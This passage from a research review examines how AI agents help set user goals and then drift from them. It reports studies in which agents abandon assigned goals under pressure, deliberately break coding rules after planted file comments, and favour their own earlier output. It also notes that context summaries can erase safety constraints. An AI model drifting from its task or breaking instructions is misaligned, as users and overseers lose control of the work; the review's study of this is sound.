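contribution to r = Σ I(a → r).

The method measures who shaped the goal by counting only actions that proposed ideas or requirements, not actions that carried them out. It also counts indirect influence. If the agent asks whether the trip should include a museum and the user then requests one, the agent gets some of the credit.

In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. It rarely set the overall aim but contributed more to the detailed requirements. In data analysis, it eventually introduced more of these requirements than the users did. For example, the manager might choose the months and the audience for a sales report, while the agent decides how to treat a sale in May that a customer returned in August.

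In simulations, AI assistants created 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only loose directions. They also created more when they had to send a message before using a tool (43%) than when they could act without one (25%). Such messages let the user object, but they also give the agent more chances to shape the goal. The correlation between the number of requirements and the quality of the final work was almost exactly zero.

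People may not notice how much the AI has decided. Kim and colleagues had 10 people plan trips with an AI and then look at a CoTrace analysis of their conversations. Nine said it showed them something they had missed. One agreed with the result but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants lowered their ratings of their own share in carrying out the task by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The group was small, and the scores on the screen may have influenced these ratings.

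### Whether people act on goals that AI wrote

Whether the manager feels committed to the plan matters little if the agent can finish the sales report in ten minutes. Commitment matters more when the plan leaves work for the person, as Nora's did. The clearest evidence comes from personal goals, where the person has to do everything.

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. They then randomly assigned them either to write three goals themselves or to receive three that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. People who received goals had to retype them word for word, so that both groups did some typing. Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a second survey.

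| | Wrote their own goals | Received AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the wording (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt that the goals were their own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Felt that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Commitment two weeks later (1–7) | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Had acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

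The goals the AI wrote were more specific and easier to measure, with more numbers and deadlines, but people did less to achieve them and remembered them less accurately. People's sense of ownership fell most among those with little confidence in their general ability to succeed, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

Chi and colleagues attribute the difference in motivation to ownership, which in their analysis accounted for 32% of the effect on later action. But they didn't assign people to feel more or less ownership, so this evidence is correlational. The AI may also have chosen goals that suited people less. People writing their own goals could pick something they already wanted to do, or had already started, and would then be more likely to report having acted. The experiment shows that AI-written goals led to less action, but it can't fully separate the effect of who wrote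 a goal from the effect of its content.

Chi and colleagues also tested an extreme case, because participants couldn't edit the AI's goals or discuss them. Workplace researchers call these assigned goals, and found that explaining one could achieve much of what participation in setting it did. Chi and colleagues didn't test goals that came with an explanation.

### Whether asking protects ownership better than proposing

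An agent could let the person write the goal or plan and ask only about what is missing. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that did this and chatbots that offered suggestions. They randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots, and each person set a personal goal and planned an action toward it.

| Chatbot | Specificity of the goal (0–4) | Quality of the action plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) |
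|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed messages with general advice | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 |
| Scripted guidance, one step at a time | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 |
| Guidance and tailored suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 |
| Guidance and follow-up questions | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 |
| Guidance, suggestions and questions | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 |

The follow-up questions clearly improved the goals. If someone named no deadline, for example, the chatbot asked for one before moving on. Suggestions brought no significant improvement over the scripted guidance.

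Commitment didn't rise along with quality. Schimpf and colleagues report no significant overall difference in commitment between the simplest chatbot and the one with all three features. They estimate the gap at 0.10, but the averages in their table differ by 0.26, so its size is uncertain. People who used the full chatbot also reported a significantly weaker intention to act. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that making a goal specific shows people how much work it involves. If so, a drop in commitment could be a sensible correction.

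Questions can also put pressure on the user. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examines a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. The form asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when someone hesitated. People who were asked to decide most often ended with the most doubt, but someone who already had doubts would probably hesitate more and so be asked more often.

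In theory, asking should preserve users' sense of ownership better than proposing. According to the theory that Chi and colleagues use, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it well and putting effort into it. Someone who explains a goal in their own words does all three, while someone who accepts a finished draft may do none of them. But users can also answer a question with little thought. A user who clicks one of two options the agent wrote has some control over the goal but has put little into it, and may feel less ownership than a user who rewrites half of a proposed plan.

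None of these experiments tests this directly. Schimpf and colleagues come closest, but they compared questions and suggestions each with scripted guidance, not with each other, and their listed measures don't include ownership. Average commitment was almost identical with questions (3.96) and suggestions (3.93), which gives no sign of an advantage for asking. The suggestions were also examples to draw on, not a complete goal for the user to edit. Chi and colleagues compared goals written entirely by people with goals written entirely by AI, and they describe writing goals together as an open question.

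Researchers also disagree about who should write first. Chi and colleagues recommend that the person write a draft and the AI suggest revisions. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, favor systems in which the AI helps propose goals and people shape and endorse the ones that count. They point out that people often leave out objectives they later recognize as important, which a proposal could bring to their attention.

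An experiment could randomly assign people either to answer an agent's questions about their goal or to edit a goal the agent proposed, and then compare the two groups. A third group would receive goals from the first two groups without any discussion. If the people who helped write the goals acted on them more often than the people who were given the same goals, the difference would come from taking part, provided the goals suited both equally well.

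## How well do agents keep to a task once it is settled?

Agreeing on a task helps only if the agent then keeps to it. Suppose the manager has answered "fiscal" and the agent has promised to cover May to July, but the finished report includes April's sales. This error could have several causes, each needing a different fix. The harness may have shortened a long conversation and dropped the manager's answer. The answer may have stayed in the context, but the agent may have given more weight to a folder of old reports that all use calendar quarters. Or the agent may have misread the answer, for example by using fiscal months for the total but not for the breakdown by region.

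Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In most experiments on goal drift, researchers assign the goal, so the results provide a baseline for judging whether an agent keeps to a task longer when it has helped to set it.

### A trading test for goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each trading quarter was one step, and the agent read updates and bought or sold shares. Some shares suited the emissions goal and others suited a competing goal, profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

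The researchers then pressured the agents with emails from investors and employees complaining about the fund's direction, and with news articles about its competitors' success. Once an agent had started to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy. None of the emails or articles included an instruction to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

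drift = share of the budget spent on the right shares in the baseline − share spent on them under pressure.

If an agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Comparing the agent with its own baseline avoids counting poor share-picking as drift. If the agent does better under pressure, the score is 0.

In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. An agent could also drift through inaction, by keeping the polluting companies it had bought earlier. Arike and colleagues scored this separately, by how much the share of the final portfolio held in those companies exceeded the share in the baseline.

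All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the agents were under pressure and the prompt simply stated the goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should spend its whole budget on it. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

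A clearer goal therefore improved persistence even though the agent took no part in setting it. An agent that keeps to a task better after discussing it with its user may likewise be benefiting from the clearer wording that resulted.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, with profit as the goal. They measured drift from the portfolio at each step:

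drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget.

An agent with 80% of its money in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones again scores 0.2. Because only the current portfolio counts, an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to 0.

Under the original pressure, every newer model stayed close to 0 for all 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for 10 steps. Although the system prompt still stated the right goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5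 mini recovered consistently.

In a further test, each model continued from its own earlier actions. Each pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched.

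These tests suggest that a model can follow the pattern of earlier actions in its context even when its instructions say otherwise. If a user switches to a stronger model partway through a job, the new model may continue the old one's mistakes. The same tendency could make an agent keep to a task for too long. If the board asks for calendar quarters after all, an agent with a long record of work in fiscal quarters might keep using them even after the manager has dropped them.

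Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini didn't fully return to the profit goal when the prompt left out that its budget included the shares the fund already held. Once the prompt included this detail, the model consistently returned to the goal in full.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models drift because they only weakly prioritize the system prompt over later messages. They gave models a system prompt that asked for profit and a user message that asked for low emissions. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models or the standard version of Sonnet 4.5, but it had drifted more than they had in several other tests. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that follows the right instruction at the start will still follow it after a long run.

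The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recover better. Additional runs in a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of another agent's record depends heavily on the setting.

### Rules that conflict with a model's training

A model's training sometimes outweighs an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, then had them write 12 pieces of code in random order. One rule required agents to export user records under an authorized data agreement without removing personal details. Another required them to write passwords directly into test code. In the reverse experiments, the rules favored privacy or security.

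In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical violation. The researchers ran every combination ten times and checked the code automatically.

GPT-5 mini followed the rule to export full records when there were no such comments, but broke it almost every time when there were. In a third experiment, agents were given a rule to favor speed over an extra security check. GPT-5 mini's deliberate violations, as judged by another model, rose from 0% on the first task to 100% by the ninth. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks toward the end can't explain the rise.

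GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules that favored privacy or security, but in one experiment, comments about the usefulness of personal data led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a privacy rule. The values that can override an instruction therefore differ between models. An attacker who can edit a project's files could exploit this, for example by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from doing its job.

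Some of this may not be drift. The strongest comments announced a new company policy, effective immediately, which a careful programmer might reasonably have taken as an update to the rule. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly points out that testers have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. Asking the user which instruction applied would often have been the best response, but the experiment scored only the code. Saebo and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules were somewhat contrived to force a choice between two options, and that they tested only values related to safety.

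### The same instruction in pieces

When an agent settles a task by asking questions, the description is spread over several messages, which is a weakness that an assigned task doesn't have. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this alone does harm by giving models the same instruction either whole or in pieces.

One instruction asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is 5 hours, because 8 melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12 an hour. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one more fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would give 3 hours.

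Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance dropped even in conversations of only two turns. The models did worse with the pieces even though they could try again after each new fact and the conversation ended as soon as they got the answer right.

As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list. If a model does well with the list but badly with the conversation, the rewording can't be the cause.

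The best runs were only slightly worse in conversation, but results varied much more from run to run. Models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even after the user had supplied a fact that contradicted it.

Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) repeated the comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. The size of the loss depended on the model and the task, and a model that did better with whole instructions didn't necessarily hold up better in conversation.

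### Misread users or misleading replies?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misunderstand what the user intends. For example, when a user ignores a wrong answer and adds another fact, a model may treat this as approval of the answer.

To test this, the researchers had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request and passed only that request to the model doing the task. The second model followed a few guidelines that they had generated by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. This recovered about 60% of the loss for each of the three models tested.

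A memory tool that looked up facts from earlier in the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o mini's average from 53.6% to 56.5%. This was because the facts were already in the context, and the model's difficulty was in combining them.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that deleting the model's earlier replies partly restored performance on math problems divided across turns.

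They also studied real conversations. In one, a user asked for code using a technique called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead." The model wrote the new code but kept a setting that suited only UMAP. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the new code was correct. Another model judged that GPT-5.2's responses contained this kind of carryover in 104 of 729 turns. Most often, the response followed an assumption or a format from an earlier reply instead of the user's latest request.

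For 96 of these turns, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the response again. The carryover disappeared in all 96, which suggests that the content of the replies caused it, not their length. Generating the responses again with the original replies might also have removed some of the carryover.

Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in divided instructions. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations. But when they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations with clear losses, at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. With about six replies to try in each conversation, a few of these improvements could be luck.

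The two explanations overlap. In one guideline, Liu and Zhu's team told the rewriting model to use only facts from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The rewriting may therefore have helped partly by removing the replies and partly by putting the user's facts in order. Li and colleagues' small average effect suggests that the ordering matters more.

### Training models to use scattered information

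Liu and Zhu's team also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model could recover. This may be true of some real conversations, but in these experiments the user has supplied every fact by the end. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, May 2026) shows that training can help a great deal. A model can already solve the problem when it gets all the facts at once, and the researchers used this ability to train the same model for conversations, in two stages.

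In the first stage, the model was shown conversations in which the assistant waited or asked for the missing fact until it had everything it needed, then answered correctly.

In the second stage, a frozen copy of the original model received all the facts in one message, while the model in training received them over several turns and wrote its own replies along the way. Training then made the two models' final answers more alike. The quantity it reduced was

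loss = average over the answer's tokens of D(p₁, p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

The table compares rewriting the conversation, tested on four kinds of task, with this training, tested on math problems. For GPT-5.2 with whole instructions, the table shows 91.1%, the average of its four task scores, because the paper's printed average of 92.7% doesn't match those scores.

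| Remedy | Model | All in one message | In pieces | In pieces, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (Liu and Zhu's team) | GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |
| Training (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
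| | OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| | Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

Training closed 75% to 100% of the gap. Telling the models to wait until they had all the facts made little difference and sometimes hurt. After a little extra training, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and tool calls. The models were small, though, and the simulated user always cooperated and never changed its request. In a brief test with one model, accuracy held up when the user first gave a wrong value and later corrected it.

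Learning to hold back wasn't enough. The first stage of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, about two-fifths of the way to its score when given all the facts at once. Some of the remaining gap came from a new tendency to wait too long. The rest suggests that a model can know when to ask and still use the answers poorly. This could explain part of the gap in LHAW, where agents that could ask a user still scored 23 points lower than agents with complete instructions.

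### Putting the agreed task in one place

The simulated users in these experiments revealed facts one at a time whether or not the model asked, and the models often answered before they had all the facts. The results therefore don't show that clarifying questions make agents worse. An agent that asks which quarter the user means before opening the ledger avoids building on a wrong report. But its information is still scattered across the conversation, and its own earlier messages may contain guesses that the user has since corrected.

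A simple remedy is for the agent to write out the agreed task in one message before it starts. For the sales report, the message might read: "Sales for May to July, by region, without the Dublin office. The manager will email it to the board." The agent can show this to the manager and then work from it.

The results with bulleted lists support this approach. On math problems, all five models that Chen and colleagues tested scored within 3 percentage points of their original result when they got the pieces of the problem as a list in one message. When they got the pieces in conversation, they scored 21 to 28 points lower than with the list. The wording of the list can still matter. On database queries, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21 points lower with the list than with the original request, and OLMo 2 scored 10 points lower.

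In both the rewriting and list experiments, the model saw only the restated task, without the conversation that led to it. Adding a summary to the end of a long conversation may work less well, because the old guesses remain in the context. But deleting the whole conversation would remove replies that the user might refer to later. In real conversations, Huang and Choshen's team got the best results by keeping the user's messages and shortening each of the model's replies to one sentence. Quality was often better than with the full history.

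The user should check the restatement, because a mistake in it will affect everything that follows. Even with rewriting, the three models in the table scored 13 to 18 points lower than with the original instruction.

### Do agents follow written plans?

Even when a plan is all in one place, an agent can ignore it unless the harness enforces it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four models repaired software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and check the repair. The study compared this plan with no plan and with six variations that removed, added, reordered or repeated phases.

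They scored how closely each run followed its plan on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that aren't in the plan. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has covered two of the four phases in the right order and added nothing. It scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

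All four models repaired fewer faults without a plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral Small, which mostly went through the same phases anyway, and largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least closely. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it exactly.

Following the plan closely wasn't always best. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy faults and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Each model failed with a plan on 11 to 34 faults that it repaired without one. Much of this was chance, but in some cases the plan led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then spend the rest of the run trying to satisfy it.

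Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When the plan left out the reproduction test, GPT-5 mini and Devstral Small wrote such tests less often than with no plan, and they repaired noticeably fewer faults. Adding a sensible step to a plan could also worsen results. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan told it to run the project's existing tests first, possibly because their long output distracted it from the fault. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are less informative, because with several altered plans it often failed by writing its tool requests in the wrong format.

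Agents sometimes departed from a plan whose steps were in a bad order. When the plan put the reproduction test after the repair, Devstral Small usually still wrote the test first, which suited the way it worked. This may have served the user's goal.

Reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. According to Liu and Dehghan's team, the reminders kept agents from wandering into unrelated parts of the code. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. The reminders may therefore have helped partly by drawing attention back to the task, not only by enforcing the plan's phases.

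The developers of the harness wrote the standard plan, so the study doesn't show whether agents follow a plan more closely when they wrote it themselves or worked it out with a user. It does suggest that users should be careful about deleting steps that look unnecessary. In He and colleagues' study of joint planning, users also made some correct plans worse.

### Do agents follow written rules?

Software projects often keep their standing rules in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such rules with the code that agents later wrote in 268 real projects.

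They used a language model to extract about 14,900 instructions from the files and kept the 6,552 that explicitly called for a specific action that would leave visible evidence. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for common mistakes) didn't qualify, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. The researchers then had a model write small programs to check compliance. They obtained accepted checks for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one change made by an agent.

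On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the rules, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the remaining 8.3%.

Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the rules applied to only one change, so their result had to be 0% or 100%. But among rules that applied to at least five changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

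If agents mainly forgot rules at random, more rules would have middling compliance rates. The split suggests a more consistent cause, such as wording that agents regularly misread or existing code that they follow instead of the rule. Faulty checks could also explain it. When one of the researchers examined 94 checks, only 67 tested the rule correctly. A common fault was treating an example in the rule, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which could make a rule that agents follow look like one they never follow. Other checks counted a rule as followed unless they found a violation, which would raise the measured rates.

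Agents followed rules about how to write code more often than rules about testing (63.6% compared with 49.2%). Copilot followed its projects' rules more often than Claude Code did (66.0% compared with 52.2%). The agents worked in different projects with different rules, so this isn't a controlled comparison between them.

A developer can do the same on a smaller scale by checking a few recent changes against each rule. If the agent never follows a rule, rewriting the rule or enforcing it with an automatic check will probably work better than repeating it.

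### Finding out why an agent left the task

In the trading simulation, the goal stayed in the system prompt. Everyday products are more likely to lose a detail the user mentioned along the way. Huang and Choshen's team describe how products such as Claude Code and Codex clear old tool results or summarize early messages when the context fills up. A summary might keep "second-quarter sales report" but lose "fiscal". Safety rules can be lost in the same way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a paper by Chen, *Governance Decay*, whose subtitle describes such summaries as silently erasing safety constraints.

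A developer can often find the cause of a failure by checking what was in the context when the agent went wrong. If the word "fiscal" was no longer there, the harness should save the agreed task outside the conversation and restore it after each summary. The harness could store the task in a ledger like the one that helped small models keep track of cancelled promises.

If the word was there, the developer can copy the session at that point and ask the agent in the copy which months the report should cover. Using a copy is best because the question also acts as a reminder and could change what the agent does next. If the agent says "April to June", it has misread the answer and needs a clearer description. If it says "May to July" but keeps adding up April's sales, it has understood the task, and something else in the context is probably outweighing it, as with the models in the trading simulation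 that knew the right goal but didn't return to it. Removing the old calendar reports or starting again from the restated task may then help more than another explanation.

Waiting until the end to check can waste a lot of work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch early because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable. It therefore proposes training a second agent to watch the work in progress and step in when the first agent strays. For a sales report, a simpler safeguard would be an automatic check that every figure comes from May, June or July.

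## Does taking part in setting a task make an agent hold to it longer?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would have some agents help set a task, give other agents the same finished task, and compare how long each group keeps to it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures how much of their own plans agents complete, but its scoring method differs from those used in studies of assigned plans, so comparing the results wouldn't answer the question.

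Chi and colleagues found that people acted more often on goals they had written than on goals an AI had written for them. A sense of ownership could explain this, but an agent may have nothing like it. The evidence about models is indirect because it concerns opinions, quiz answers and investments, and much of it comes from models that were current in 2024 or 2025.

### An essay that GPT-4o seemed to choose

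Psychologists have long asked people to write essays defending a view they don't hold, then checked whether their own view moved. According to cognitive dissonance theory, their view should move more if they chose to write the essay, because they can't explain it by saying they were told to and have to square it with what they believe.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, on a topic in statistics. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model to rely on its broad knowledge and not on the essay, and asked it four questions about Putin's record. The main study had 900 conversations. In half of the prompts, the researchers ordered an essay. In the other half, they told the model that it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one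 kind and would find the other kind more useful.

The table shows the average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | Apparently chosen |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with apparent choice, about a third larger. Most of the shift therefore didn't depend on choice. Compared with the control essays, choice added about the same amount in each direction. Better essays don't seem to explain the effect of choice, which remained after the researchers controlled for another model's ratings of essay quality.

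The two prompts differed in more than choice, though. The prompt that offered a choice also explained why one kind of essay was more useful, while the other only gave an order. GPT-4o may have responded to the explanation or to the politer tone. A similar difference was central to Latham and Erez's dispute about goals at work, where most of the apparent effect of participation came from giving people a reason for the goal.

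Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything in a model's context affects its output, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first of Lehr's two studies in three ways, sometimes having the model write the essay and sometimes pasting a finished essay into the user's message. The model's ratings shifted in the essay's direction in both cases, which is good evidence that a model doesn't have to write an essay to be swayed by it. But the first study didn't compare giving the model a choice with giving it orders, so the repetitions don't explain why apparent choice enlarged the shift. To explain that effect, Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model.

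In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also offer new data that they believe invalidate the objection. This dispute matters less to someone who delegates work. If telling an agent it had a choice made it stick more firmly to a sales report, the manager would benefit whether the cause was a rudimentary self or just the words in the context.

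The comparison with people has also become less clear. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a replication with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories had students write in favor of higher tuition fees, either on instruction or with the option to refuse. These students became more favorable to the increase than students who wrote about something neutral, but being able to refuse made no difference. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses several possible reasons, including problems with how the laboratories tried to create a sense of choice.

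GPT-4o thus showed the textbook effect more clearly than people did, possibly because it had seen the experiment described in its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that naming a classic experiment in the prompt could bring out two other well-known effects, conformity and framing. If GPT-4o recognized the dissonance experiment, its ratings may be a poor guide to how it would treat a sales report.

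### Models that stick to their own answers

An agent that has helped set a task still has its own earlier words in its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such words in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, showed it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. For the second answer, they either left the first one visible or replaced it with "xx".

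Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the first ones were visible. The researchers then used Gemma to test three explanations for this difference.

- The visible answer might simply outweigh facts the model has to recall from training. They invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so that the model had nothing to recall. The rates were still 17.2% and 33.2%.
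- The model might copy its answer without rereading the question. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced its right answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real one.
- The model might favor any earlier answer. When they told it that the first answer came from another model, it changed the answer in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is no detectable difference.

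The last result is the best sign in this literature that apparent authorship can matter, because the visible answer was the same kind in both cases and only the source credited for it changed.

Gemma's attachment was fragile, however, because it also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the manager wants fiscal months, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says calendar. By the rules of probability, its confidence should become

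0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, confidence would fall from 80% to 37% instead of 63%, and the model would switch. Gemma gave way less often when it could see its own answer, but it still did so in 39.2% of cases with opposing advice. An agent like this might insist on fiscal months until a colleague questioned them.

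Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still show some attachment to their own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten frontier models often rated actions more favorably when they had just produced them. The bias was much weaker or absent when a person or another model had actually produced the action. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral dilemmas, none of eight models committed more often to a position credited to the user than to one credited to itself.

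### Investments that go wrong

If helping to choose a goal made agents hold to it blindly, they should also keep putting money into their own bad decisions. Researchers call this escalation of commitment when people do it. In the classic experiment, business students gave more money to a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had chosen it.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran a version of this experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model either chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million for research or learned that a predecessor had chosen. Five simulated years later, it divided another $20 million between them. When the chosen division had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. The difference is small,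 but it is the opposite of what escalation would produce. When the model made the first choice, the prompt also included a warning that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on good judgment, which may have made it more cautious.

Pairs of models behaved very differently. After three rounds of discussion, pairs of equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one model decided and the other only advised. Every pair's own first choice was failing, and no pairs had inherited the investment, so the study can't show that making the choice caused the escalation.

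Both kinds of pair exchanged the same number of rounds, so the length of the discussion doesn't explain the gap either. One possible reason is that equals have to agree. The old investment is an obvious point to agree on, and each message in favor of it gives the other model more text to follow. An adviser can object and leave the decision to someone else. A user and an agent are closer to the pair with an adviser, because the user makes the final decision.

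The 99.2% figure should also be treated with caution. Barkett and colleagues report the consumer division's average share of the money as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, the same digits as the escalation rates. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487.

In another of their experiments, a story about earlier decisions was enough to produce commitment, even though the model had not made them. The prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, and the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the story also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a divorce and a child's college fees, so the model may have funded the division to protect the character's finances.

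Simpler tests have found little or no effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested for a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three.

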